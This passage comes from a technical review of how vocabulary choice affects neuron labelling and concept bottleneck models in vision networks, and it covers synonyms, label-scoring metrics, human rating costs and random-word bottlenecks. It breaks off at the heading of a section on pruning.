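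Neuron 239 is labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal, which is more than a difference in wording. It is one of seven neurons labeled "pool table" with ADE20k, and each has a different label with Pascal: airplane, ceiling, horse, food, bird, motorbike and television. A count of unique detectors would therefore include one concept for these neurons with ADE20k and seven with Pascal. Five of the seven "pool table" scores are below 0.07, so the label may often have been the best of several poor matches.

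Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether these neurons simply respond to two things. Of the 69 neurons in the appendix count, only seven passed the threshold for both of their labels. But the images in the two datasets differ a lot. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images, and Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room visible. Switching datasets changes both the images and the available words, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

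Using the same word doesn't make the results agree either. Ramaswamy and colleagues also fitted concept activation vectors, which are directions in a network's feature space that separate images with a concept from images without it. They fitted vectors for 32 concepts in each dataset and compared the two vectors for each word. The mean cosine similarity was 0.078, where 1 would mean the same direction. Random directions in 512 dimensions, the size of this space, typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so the two vectors for a word such as "box" or "rock" are on average only slightly more similar than random directions.

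Yet the vectors detected their concepts well, with a mean area under the curve of about 0.9 in each dataset. When many features are correlated, very different weightings of them can separate the same images, so a low cosine similarity doesn't prove that "rock" means something different in the two datasets. Using each dataset's "rock" vector to find rocks in the other would be a better test.

More recent work has not settled how to count reworded labels. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) searches Google Images for a neuron's label and confirms the label if at least 80% of the images found activate the neuron. One confirmed neuron is labeled "snowy_mountain" and another "snow, mountain". Both labels may be right, but they describe nearly the same concept. The study confirmed 32 of 64 neurons using one dataset and 19 using another, but it also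 changed the network, so the difference can't be attributed to the vocabulary.

### Terms that are hard to learn or too many to use

An explanation such as "bathroom, because of the toilet and the countertop" seems to imply that the network recognises toilets and countertops first. To test whether this is plausible, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers for the concepts on features from an ImageNet network, then compared their performance with the scene classifier's performance on its classes. The median average precision, adjusted for how common each concept is, was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the Places classes. For a set of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

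"Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its most important concepts scored lower, from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". A network that detects screen doors so poorly is unlikely to use them to recognise bathrooms. Part of the gap may exist because the concepts are small in the picture or have few labelled examples, which would make them hard for the test classifier even if the scene network handled them well. But researchers use these terms mainly because they were already labelled, which doesn't show that a network needs them.

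A vocabulary can also be too large for readers to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to find concepts in photographs and then guess which of four classes the model had predicted.

| Explanation shown | Concepts found, of those present | Correct guesses | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
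| Example images only | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than about 32 concepts. This limit comes mostly from people's preferences, since 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. People missed more concepts at 16 than at 8, but their guesses about the model hardly changed, and performance didn't drop suddenly at 32. The limit applies to the terms shown in one explanation, so a method can still search a list of thousands. But synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch" would needlessly take up two of those few places.

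### Longer lists and the right list

With CLIP-Dissect, a researcher can change the vocabulary without changing the images. Oikarinen and Weng did this for the output neurons of ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet. Each output neuron represents one class, so its correct name is known. The researchers used a sentence encoder, which places texts with similar meanings close together, to measure how similar each assigned label was to the class name.

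| List of terms | Number of terms | Mean similarity to the class name |
|---|---|---|
| Common English words | 3,000 | 0.416 |
| Broden's terms | about 1,200 | 0.420 |
| Common English words | 10,000 | 0.470 |
| Common English words | 20,000 | 0.526 |
| ImageNet class names | 1,000 | 0.975 |

The method, the neurons and the pictures were the same in every row, so the whole rise from 0.416 to 0.975 comes from changing the list. Longer lists of common words did better, but length was not the main factor. Broden's terms slightly outperformed a list of common words more than twice as long, and the thousand ImageNet class names did far better than 20,000 words. Many of those class names are phrases, such as "little blue heron", that a list of single words can't contain.

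With the 20,000 words and different pictures, the similarity ranged from 0.366 to 0.526, a much narrower spread. A similarity of 0.526 therefore doesn't measure the method alone. Publishing it next to the best similarity that any word in the list could have achieved would show how much of the shortfall is due to missing words.

Oikarinen and Weng also report how often the label was exactly right, but only for lists that contain the correct names. With the ImageNet names, it was right for 95.0% of the neurons. If the class is called "sofa", exact matching counts "couch" as completely wrong, just as it would "tree". The sentence encoder gives "couch" nearly full credit because it means almost the same as "sofa". Text encoders also give some credit to labels that are only related, and the amount depends on the encoder. Network Dissection's labels for the same neurons scored 0.295 with the sentence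 encoder and 0.693 with CLIP's text encoder.

In a further test, the probe images came from CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds. CLIP-Dissect still found the correct breed for 46 of the 118 neurons that detect dog breeds, and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified the neurons for two kinds of heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Network Dissection can't do this, because a concept that appears in none of the images has an overlap of zero.

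The pictures clearly carried some information, since random guesses among so many names would almost never be the right breed. Perhaps a heron neuron responds weakly to long necks, and CLIP also rates pictures with long necks as slightly closer to "heron" than it rates other pictures. But the specific name comes from the text. The list includes "little blue heron" and the text encoder has a vector for it, so the method can assign that name without ever checking that a heron is present.

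Oikarinen and Weng present this as a surprising ability, and it is one when the neuron really does detect herons. But the same ability means that when nobody knows what a neuron does, its label is no evidence that the probe images show the thing it names. A mammography unit could get the label "peri-implant fluid" even if no probe image shows the fluid.

### The cost of a duplicate

In CLIP-Dissect, where the terms share a total probability of 1 on each image, the loss from an exact duplicate is easy to calculate. If a term fits an image with weight $e$ and all the other terms together have weight $R$, its probability is $p = e/(e+R)$. With a second copy in the list, it becomes

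$$p' = \frac{e}{2e + R} = \frac{p}{1+p}$$

A dominant term's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.47. A term that starts at 0.0100 falls only to 0.0099, because other terms already held nearly all the weight.

The score doesn't fall as much as the probability, because the last part of the score corrects for the term's average fit across the layer, and the duplicate lowers that average too. Suppose a layer has two units and the score uses one image for each, at full weight. If the term has a probability of 0.90 on both images, the duplicate halves both the fit and the average, and the score doesn't change.

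The offset is only partial if the probabilities are 0.90 for unit A and 0.30 for unit B, which the duplicate lowers to 0.47 and 0.23. Without the correction, unit A's score would drop by 0.64. With it, the score drops from 0.41 to 0.30, and unit B's score rises from −0.69 to −0.42, though nothing about unit B has changed. The correction also explains why deleting "couch" made so little difference in the earlier example with five photographs. Deleting it raised the probability of "sofa" on the living room picture from 0.49 to 0.89 but moved the score only from 0.640 to 0.675.

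In real lists, the probabilities are usually far too small for this to matter. Suppose one term fits an image better than every other term by 0.15, a large margin for CLIP. With the usual setting $a = 10$, its probability is about 0.006 in a list of 763 terms and 0.0002 in a list of 20,000. A duplicate would lower either probability by less than 1%. For the term to reach 0.90 in the shorter list, $a$ would have to be about 59.

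In a long list, then, duplicates do their damage mainly through near-ties and distorted counts.

### Resampling the pictures

Yan and colleagues also used the 100 resampled runs they reported in December 2025 to replace the single label with a set of labels. They ranked the terms by how often each one won, then added them to the set, most frequent first, until it accounted for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

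An ambiguous concept set handles overlapping terms rather well. If "sofa" won 55 runs and "couch" 43, the set would contain both, and a reader could see that the neuron's meaning was hardly in doubt. A set with "sofa" and "tree" would be the same size but much more worrying, so set size is a poor measure of confusion unless synonyms are grouped first. Exact copies have the opposite effect because they tie in every run, and a program that always picks the one listed first would make the label look perfectly stable.

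Yan and colleagues observe that CLIP-Dissect tends to give neurons abstract labels, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", while Network Dissection gives concrete ones. This difference probably comes more from the word lists than from the methods, because Network Dissection's labels came from Broden, which covers only things like objects, textures and colours. An appendix compares the methods more fairly, with further examples in which both use Broden's images and terms.

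The theory in the paper helps to separate two properties of a vocabulary, its length and how specific its terms are. When the similarity measure is plain accuracy, the bound on the error for all the terms at once, with a confidence of 95%, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/0.05)}{2N}}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of terms and $N$ the number of images. With 50,000 images, the bound is 0.0104 for about 1,200 terms and 0.0117 for 20,000. A list nearly 17 times as long makes the estimates only 12% less certain.

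Specific terms can loosen the bound much more, because they are true of few images. For the area under the curve, the bound for a single term with the same 50,000 images is 0.028 when the term is true of one image in 20, and 0.19 when it is true of one in 1,000. A researcher who replaces "dog" with a hundred breeds can describe a unit more precisely, but will be less sure that each description is right.

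None of these guarantees accounts for how the terms relate to each other, which Yan and colleagues list as a limitation. The guarantee for the label sets also assumes that the list contains the right term, which is often doubtful.

### Adding terms by contrast

Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, address missing terms by writing new ones for each unit. For every image that strongly activates the unit, they find a very similar image that activates it less than average. They show both groups to a model that can describe images and ask what appears in the first group but not in the second.

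With three proposals for each of 200 units, showing the model contrasting groups of images produced 529 different labels out of 600, compared with 390 when it saw only the active images. The labels from contrasting groups also tended to match the units' activations better, so the extra variety isn't just noise. But the 529 labels could still include many rewordings, and adding them to a list may create new overlaps.

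The second part of the method uses the contrast to choose among labels. It takes CLIP's vector for an active image and subtracts the part that points in the same direction as the vector for the similar, inactive image. The remainder should represent the feature the unit responds to. One unit's most active images nearly all showed spiders in webs, and the older methods labelled it "spider" or "garden_spider". The contrasting images contained spiders and insects but no webs, and the new method chose "spider_web". Generated pictures of spider webs activated the unit much more strongly than pictures generated for the older labels.

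"Spider" and "spider web" are nearly co-extensive, meaning true of exactly the same probe images. Contrast can separate them if some image shows one without the other, but it can't separate "sofa" from "couch", because every picture of a sofa is also a picture of a couch.

Subtracting too much also causes errors. For a unit that responds to elephants, the contrasting images showed other animals in similar surroundings. Full subtraction removed much of the information that an elephant is an animal, and the label became "elephant_tree", the name of a plant. Subtracting half as much gave "african_elephant".

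Bouanani and colleagues also tested the vocabulary separately from the method. They started with the class names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and added the generated labels. They then used a diffusion model to make images of each chosen label and measured how strongly these images activated the unit, as a percentage of its highest activation on the probe images.

| Units and naming method | ImageNet-21k names | With labels from active images | With labels from contrasting groups |
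|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect | 31.1 | 36.4 | 38.9 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive projection | 34.4 | 39.1 | 41.2 |
| Standard sparse autoencoder, CLIP-Dissect | 33.4 | 34.2 | 33.3 |
| Standard sparse autoencoder, contrastive projection | 34.7 | 35.2 | 35.3 |

For ResNet-50, a better list of labels helped more than a better method. CLIP-Dissect gained 7.8 points from the contrastive labels, but switching to the contrastive method with the original list gained only 3.3. The contrastive method chose a contrastive label for 95 of the 200 units, so even a very large vocabulary had lacked the best-fitting term for nearly half of them. The sparse autoencoder gained almost nothing, perhaps because its existing names were already good enough.

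In a smaller test on 64 units of a skin cancer model, the original label list contained only eight diagnoses. Bouanani and colleagues used another vision-language model to estimate how strongly each label was present in real images, then measured how well those estimates correlated with the unit's activation. With the eight diagnoses, CLIP-Dissect did best at 21.5%, while contrastive projection with half subtraction reached 16.7%. With the contrastive labels added, the contrastive method led by 25.3% to 22.9%. That lead is uncertain because the standard errors are above two points, but a researcher who had tested only the short list would probably have preferred CLIP-Dissect.

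## Scoring labels that are too broad, too narrow or equivalent

When two vocabularies give one unit different labels, such as "plant" and "potted plant", a researcher needs a score to choose the label that better matches what the unit does. Oikarinen and colleagues compare the available scores in a framework called NeuronEval, which describes any evaluation with two lists of numbers and a formula.

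The unit's activation vector, $a_k$, contains one activation per probe image. The term's presence vector, $c_t$, contains the probability that the concept is present in each image. These probabilities can come from existing labels, a model, or the share of human raters who see the concept. The metric is a formula that turns the two vectors into one score, $s_M(a_k, c_t)$.

Evaluations from 19 earlier studies fit this description, but comparing a label's wording with a correct name, as Oikarinen and Weng did for ImageNet classes, does not. Oikarinen and colleagues consider such comparisons unreliable in general, because many units have no single correct description.

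### A unit that responds to pets

The paper's example has six probe images, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the dogs and the cat only, so the right label is "pet". Two of the metrics are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{B(a_k)\cdot B(c_t)}{\lVert B(a_k)\rVert_1} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{B(a_k)\cdot B(c_t)}{\lVert B(c_t)\rVert_1}$$

where $B$ turns every entry into 1 (active, or present) or 0. Recall is the share of active images that contain the concept, and precision is the share of images with the concept that activate the unit. These definitions treat the activation as the truth and the term as a prediction of it. Some papers do the reverse, which swaps the two names. Intersection over union (IoU), the score in Network Dissection, here counts whole images instead of pixels.

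| Term | Images with the concept | Of these, active | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only IoU ranks "pet" above every other label. "Animal" gets the same perfect score as "pet" on recall, which doesn't penalise labels for being too broad, and "dog" and "cat" tie with "pet" on precision, which doesn't penalise labels for being too narrow.

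Even IoU works only if the right term is in the list. Without "pet", "dog" scores highest, at 0.67. If a second cat replaced one of the dogs, "cat" would score highest instead, although the unit would be the same. When the right term is missing, the choice between two narrow labels can depend only on how many pictures of each animal the researcher happened to collect.

Recall matters because many human tests measure it. In a typical test, people see the images that activate a unit most and judge whether the label fits them. The ratings behind CLIP-Dissect's cutoff of 0.16 and the radiologist's check of neuron 242 in the mammography study were both roughly of this kind. The label "breast tissue" would presumably have passed the radiologist's check too, for every unit in the network.

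### Removing half the labels, or doubling them

Oikarinen and colleagues turn the pets example into two general tests, and the score should fall in both. The Missing Labels test starts from a good term for a unit and changes each "present" label to "absent" with probability one half, which imitates a term that is too narrow. The Extra Labels test marks the concept as present in more randomly chosen images until there are about twice as many "present" labels, which imitates a term that is too broad.

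A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units in both tests. The tests used real units from eight settings, including neurons in final and hidden layers, concept neurons in bottleneck models, and linear probes. Some came from image models, tested on ImageNet, Places and a set of bird photographs, and others came from language models. The tests also used simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. These concepts were present in anywhere from half of the inputs to one in 10,000.

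Five of the 18 metrics passed. The table lists them first, then some that failed, and gives the share of real units for which each metric's score fell.

| Metric | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 93.7% | 99.8% |
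| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC (area under the ROC curve) | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, with half the sample from top images | 87.8% | 60.3% |

F1 and IoU are nearly the same test, since F1 equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$ and always ranks terms in the same order.

Recall fails because it excludes every image on which the unit is inactive. Extra labels on those images therefore don't lower the score, and an extra label on an active image raises it.

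AUC fails because most concepts are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images contain a concept and a unit is active on exactly those 100. Doubling the number of images labeled as containing the concept adds 100 wrong labels, so half of these labels are wrong. AUC is the chance that a random active image has a higher presence value than a random inactive one, with ties counted as half. Only about one inactive image in a thousand has a wrong label, so AUC falls from 1 to 0.9995, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 and correlation from 1 to about 0.71. In the simulations too, AUC did not detect the change for any unit whose concept was this rare or rarer, but it did when the concept was present in at least one image in a hundred. Accuracy has the same weakness because it depends mostly on the many images without the concept.

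Correlation loses its advantage if the sample is biased. Some studies save money by taking half their sample from a unit's most active inputs. Correlation then behaves more like recall and fails the Extra Labels test.

The results are less clear for WPMI, the family of scores that includes CLIP-Dissect's SoftWPMI. WPMI passed the simulated tests, but with real units it detected the doubled labels only 58.8% of the time. Apart from its penalty for common terms, a WPMI score depends only on active images, as recall does, so broad terms go undetected if the penalty's weight $\lambda$ is too small. CLIP-Dissect estimates the penalty differently, so the result may not apply exactly to SoftWPMI.

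Random labels only crudely imitate real broad and narrow terms, which differ in systematic ways, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on the final layer of a vision transformer with real superclasses and subclasses from WordNet, a database of word relations. The same five metrics passed. IoU was fairly close to the limit, falling for 91.6% of units when a large subclass replaced the right class. AUC detected real superclasses for 52% of units, against 17% for random ones, perhaps because the next class up often contains far more than twice as many images.

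So good metrics exist for overlap where one term names a class and the other its subclass. But passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes them, yet adding 1 to all of a unit's activations ruins the metric's ranking of terms, even though the next layer could easily cancel out that change.

### Terms with the same presence vector

No metric in the framework can distinguish co-extensive terms. If $t$ and $u$ are true of the same probe images, then $c_t = c_u$, so $s_M(a_k, c_t) = s_M(a_k, c_u)$ for every unit $k$ and every metric $M$.

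Among the six animals, "domestic animal" and "pet" both apply to only the two dogs and the cat, so both terms have an IoU of 1. Adding a photograph of a cow would break the tie, whereas adding more dogs and cats would not. If the unit stays inactive on the cow, "pet" keeps its score of 1 and "domestic animal" falls to 0.75. If the cow activates the unit, the scores are reversed.

Large collections have the same problem. *CURI* (Vedantam, Szlam and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark for learning concepts from a few examples. Its images are computer-generated scenes with two to five simple objects, and its concepts are rules, such as "all objects have the same color", that a program generates from a grammar. To find equivalent rules, Vedantam and colleagues evaluated the rules on 990,000 images and grouped the ones that gave identical results. Most rules had a unique pattern of results, but the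 largest groups contained up to 80 rules.

Some of these rules are equivalent in meaning, such as "A is greater than B" and "B is less than A". Others are equivalent only on this collection of images. For example, no object in it has a size over 0.7 or a location over 8, so "size over 0.7" and "location over 8" are both false of every image. The benchmark kept only rules that were true of at least ten images, so these two presumably appear only as parts of longer rules.

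A single new scene could tell the two rules apart. An object of size 0.9 at location 3 makes the first rule true and the second false, but none of the 990,000 existing scenes contains one because the program that drew them never makes such an object. No scene could separate "A is greater than B" from "B is less than A". A practical way to sort co-extensive terms is therefore to try to describe an image that would fit one term and not the other. If such an image could exist, the probe set has a gap, and if not, the list of terms has a duplicate.

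Terms that are true of no probe image are all co-extensive with one another. If a collection of mammograms can't show "peri-implant fluid" or "radial folds", the correct presence vector for either term is all zeros. Recall and IoU are then zero, and correlation is undefined because it divides by a standard deviation of zero. A dissector such as CLIP would still give the two terms different numbers, as it did for "sofa" and "couch". Because the true presence vectors are identical, that difference comes from the dissector, and the resulting ranking contains no information about the unit.

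Synonyms can also distort the evaluation of metrics. In another test, on units with known functions, Oikarinen and colleagues measured how reliably each metric scored the right term above the wrong ones. Correlation did best, averaging 0.877 out of 1. But the test counts only one term per unit as right. If the list contained an exact synonym of every term, each right answer would tie with one counted as wrong, and even a perfect metric would score 0.5.

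### Asking people about more than the top images

Calculating a correlation requires presence values for the whole range of images, and these are expensive if people supply them. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), labelling 50,000 images for a single unit and a single term costs about $600. Paid raters in this study were also wrong about 23% of the time. An ImageNet class has 50 of the 50,000 validation images, so with one rater per image, that error rate would produce about 38 correct "present" labels and nearly 11,500 false ones.

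The study reduces the number of images by choosing them unevenly. A uniform sample of 180 would contain, on average, 0.18 images of such a class. The method instead uses SigLIP, a vision-language model similar to CLIP, to estimate where the concept is present, and mostly draws images in proportion to

$$|\bar a_{ki}\,\bar c_{ti}|$$

the size of the product of the standardised activation and the standardised estimate. One draw in five comes from the uniform distribution. Each image then gets a weight that corrects for how likely it was to be drawn, which avoids the bias of simply adding top images to a sample.

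To account for raters' mistakes, the method uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a concept is present, given the ratings. Suppose a concept is present in 5% of images and raters err 23% of the time. If all three raters say yes, the probability is 66%. If two say yes and one says no, it is only 15%, although a majority vote would record the concept as present.

Together the two steps cut costs about 40-fold. The main study then rated labels from five naming methods for 100 units in each of two networks, or 1,000 unit-label pairs, for $2,160. Even the best method averaged a correlation of only about 0.2. Two methods that use large language models to write descriptions did no better than simpler ones, partly because they describe only the images that activate a unit most and so produce labels that are too specific. A recall test would have been unlikely to detect this if the narrow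 label fitted all of the top images.

The study is weak on ambiguous terms. To measure the raters' error rate, the researchers compared ratings with ImageNet's class labels, which they took as the truth. They chose units with unambiguous concepts, such as "lizard", according to the study's first version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). That is sensible for measuring carelessness, but it leaves out ambiguous concepts. Agreement among the paid raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.40 on the unambiguous concepts and only 0.27 and 0.19 on the labels in the main study. Three of the researchers reached 0.77 on the unambiguous concepts, so much of the paid raters' disagreement there was probably carelessness. The lower agreement in the main study suggests that many real labels are vague or hard to apply.

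The formula treats all disagreement as error about the picture, even when people disagree only about what a word means, such as whether a stool counts as a "chair". Asking more people then produces false certainty. With the same assumptions as before, 55 yes votes out of 100 give a probability above 99.9% that the concept is present, and 45 give a probability of almost zero.

Another option is to replace the fixed 5% with SigLIP's own estimate for each image. If that estimate is 60%, two yes votes out of three give a probability of 83% instead of 15%. This reduced the error in the validation, but it reintroduces the biases of a vision-language model into a human test. The method that did best, Linear Explanations, also used SigLIP to choose its labels. With a uniform starting probability, it still had the highest average, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant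 in either network.

Synonyms should score fairly well with human raters, because anyone who sees a sofa will also accept "couch". But the study draws a separate sample for each label, so two synonyms could still get different scores by chance. Terms that apply to nearly the same images, such as "spider" and "spider web", are hard to tell apart because the sampling rule would mostly choose pictures of spiders in webs, which fit both. Choosing images on which SigLIP's estimates for the two terms differ most would separate them better.

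### A language model that marks duplicates

The alternative is to look for equivalent terms in the words themselves, as Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) do for text in *Retrieval is Enough*. They compare three methods that list five main concepts of a passage using only a language model's activations. To avoid rewarding a method for naming one theme several times, they have another language model read each list and mark any concept that overlaps heavily with an earlier one. A marked concept gets no credit for importance, and the redundancy score is the number of marked concepts divided by four, the most that can be marked in a list of five.

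Under the instructions, a concept is redundant if it is a near-synonym of another ("Fisheries" and "Fishing") or falls entirely within another ("Tax incentives" and "Tax law"). Concepts that are merely related, such as "Mining" and "Coal", should be kept. One of the three methods, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, scored 0.24 for redundancy on summaries of US bills and 0.31 on Wikipedia paragraphs, so roughly one concept per list repeated an earlier one. The other two methods scored below about 0.10. Balasubramanian and Feizi don't report how well the redundancy marks agree with human judgments.

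This judge receives only the words, so its mistakes are nearly the opposite of those made by comparing presence vectors. The table shows the results of applying the judge's written instructions to some of the pairs above.

| Pair of terms | Presence on the probe images | By the judge's instructions | An image that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sofa", "couch" | Identical | Redundant | None |
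| "pet", "domestic animal" | Identical for the six animals | Redundant | A cow |
| "size over 0.7", "location over 8" | Identical (never true) | Not redundant | A large object at location 3 |
| "pet", "animal" | Different | Redundant | The bear, already included |

The last pair causes the most trouble when naming units. Treating a class and its subclass as one theme is reasonable when counting the topics of a passage. But "pet" and "animal" mean different things as labels for a unit, and the tests in NeuronEval are meant to distinguish such labels. If "animal" came first in a concept set, the judge would mark both "pet" and "dog" for removal, since both are kinds of animal. The best available IoU for the pets unit would then fall from 1 to 0.5, the score of "animal".

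The redundancy score also depends on the order of the list. In the order "dog", "cat", "animal", only "animal" overlaps with an earlier term, so the score is 0.5. If "animal" comes first, both later terms fall within it and the score is 1. If a mammography list began with "calcification", the same rule would remove every specific type of calcification after it, whether suspicious or harmless.

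## Concept bottleneck models with meaningless or duplicated concepts

A concept bottleneck model can often classify accurately with a bad list of terms, even though the terms are part of the classifier. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) built bottlenecks for ImageNet100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, from two lists unrelated to the photographs. One held 2,500 random strings of letters, such as "psybxtfoxqxlw", and the other held words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law, such as "jurisprudentes". Both models classified over 85% of the images correctly. A plain classifier on the same image features, without concepts, reached 91.3%.

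### Two linear layers make one

Many recent bottleneck models use a vision-language model to supply the concept scores, so that nobody has to label images. A frozen network turns an image $x$ into a vector of features $f(x)$. A first linear layer, the matrix $W_c$, turns the features into one score per term, and training pushes these scores towards the vision-language model's similarity between the image and each term. A second linear layer, $W_f$, turns the scores into a prediction. The whole model computes

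$$W_f\,\bigl(W_c f(x)\bigr) = (W_f W_c)\,f(x) = W f(x)$$

A linear concept layer followed by a linear classifier is equivalent to a single linear classifier on the image features, because the product of two matrices is a matrix. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem.

A small example shows how replacing meaningful concept words with meaningless ones can leave the predictions unchanged. Suppose the network has two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and the best class score is $3f_1 - f_2$. If the score for "sofa" is $f_1 + f_2$ and the score for "tree" is $f_1 - f_2$, weights of 1 and 2 give that class score. If the concepts are instead "yeoxs", with the score $2f_1 + f_2$, and "mdacdbud", with the score $f_1 + f_2$, weights of 4 and −5 also give it. The two models agree on every image, but the second explains its predictions with "yeoxs" and "not mdacdbud".

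This works whenever the concept scores preserve the information in the features. A list with too few terms would lose some of that information, but the list can be shorter than the feature vector. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, cite earlier studies in which random words did as well as sensible ones once the list was about half as long as the vector. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, give a likely reason. A network's activations tend to occupy far fewer dimensions than the vector has entries, and the list needs only enough terms to cover those dimensions. They also tested random directions instead of words as "concepts". On CIFAR-100, bottlenecks with real vocabularies, including Broden's, did only marginally better than bottlenecks with the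 same number of random directions.

### Adding a non-linear layer

Tapli and colleagues address this problem by putting a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, between two linear layers in the part of the model that computes the concept scores, so the layers' matrices no longer multiply into one. With this change, replacing the relevant terms with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points, and the results varied more over ten runs.

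The concept list now affects accuracy, but the words still fall far short of determining the prediction. The non-linear model reached about 85.5% accuracy with relevant terms and roughly 60% with random strings, while guessing among 100 classes would give 1%.

The way these models learn their scores gives a reason to expect this. If we ignore standardisation, the target for term $k$ is $t_k \cdot e(x)$, where $t_k$ is the vision-language model's vector for the term and $e(x)$ is its vector for the image. The best possible prediction from the features is $t_k \cdot \bar e(x)$, where $\bar e(x)$ is the average of $e$ over all images with those features. The best predictions for the whole list are $T\bar e(x)$, where row $k$ of $T$ is $t_k$. The choice of terms affects only $T$, and a linear classifier can undo $T$ if the list has enough distinct terms. A perfectly trained non-linear model would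 therefore be just as accurate with random strings as with good terms.

If that is right, the 25 points come from imperfect training, or from the penalty on the classifier's weights. A linear layer's errors in fitting its targets are linear in the features, so the classifier can compensate for them, but it can't compensate for the errors of a non-linear layer. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove a related result for random directions followed by an invertible function such as tanh. A classifier flexible enough to invert the function can recover the original activations and reproduce the original predictions exactly.

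With relevant terms and no other changes, the ReLU also lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 82.3%. Tapli and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by training the classifier to imitate the plain classifier's outputs, and the 25-point comparison uses models trained this way. But imitation rewards a bottleneck for reconstructing whatever the plain classifier uses, whether or not the terms express it. They acknowledge that such models still need testing for leakage, in which the concept scores give the classifier information about the class that the terms don't express.

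Another defence is to limit how many terms may contribute to a prediction. De Santis and colleagues count how many terms, on average, make up 95% of the total contribution to a class score. In their bottleneck for bird photographs, sensible terms clearly beat random words when the limit was three to five terms, but random words did about as well when it was ten or more.

Even a strict limit fails if the labels reveal the class. In VLG-CBM, a popular design, an object detector looks for each term only in images of the classes the term belongs to. With random words as terms, this model nearly matched the accuracy of the unrestricted network while using only one or two terms per prediction. A random word that the detector can mark only on images of one species is another name for that species. When De Santis and colleagues had the detector search every image for every term, accuracy fell substantially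 for both real and random terms.

Schmalwasser and colleagues use a more direct check, replacing the trained classifier with the true rule. Their synthetic images show objects that differ in shape, colour and texture, and the correct concepts determine which of the 36 classes is correct. With concept labels from the object detector, the trained classifier was right nearly every time, but the true rule applied to the same concept scores was right 4% of the time, barely above the 3% expected from guessing. With labels from CLIP, the classifier was right 99% of the time and the rule 54%. The check requires knowing the true rule, which is rarely known for photographs.

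### Measuring a list by its entropy

Since accuracy reveals so little about a list, Tapli and colleagues propose to score the list before training a bottleneck. A vision-language model computes the similarity of an image to every term. After standardising these values, the researchers keep the 100 highest for the image and convert them into probabilities $p_j$ that add up to 1. The score is the entropy

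$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{100} p_j \ln p_j$$

averaged over the images. If a few terms stand out, the entropy is low. If all 100 fit equally well, it reaches its maximum, $\ln 100 = 4.61$.

| List of terms | ImageNet100 | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant terms | 3.66 | 4.31 |
| Roman law | 4.50 | 4.49 |
| Random strings | 4.57 | 4.55 |

The entropy $H$ is easier to interpret as $e^H$, the number of equally strong terms that would have the same entropy. On ImageNet100, $e^H$ is 39 for the relevant list and 90 for Roman law. On the birds, it is 74 for the bird attribute list and 89 for Roman law, a much smaller gap.

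List length, rather than meaning, may explain part of the entropy gap between the bird attributes and the random strings. The bird list has 370 terms, so its top 100 are more than a quarter of the list and include many weak matches. The top 100 of 2,500 random strings all come from the upper end, so their scores are closer together and their entropy is higher. If the scores of meaningless terms follow a normal curve, as they roughly do, cutting such a list from 2,500 to 370 terms lowers the entropy from about 4.51 to 4.42, which is over a third of the gap.

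The result also depends on the vision-language model. The values in the table come from SAIL. With CLIP, the relevant terms and Roman law scored 4.479 and 4.480 on ImageNet100, and on the birds Roman law had the better, lower entropy, 4.42 against 4.46. With another model, FLAIR, Roman law had the lower entropy on ImageNet100 too. Tapli and colleagues describe the separation as consistent across models, which these numbers don't support, though they advise judging a list separately for each model. SAIL also gave the lowest bottleneck accuracy with all four image networks, so a researcher might choose CLIP for its accuracy and end up with a measure that doesn't favor bird attributes over Roman law.

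### The pruning test

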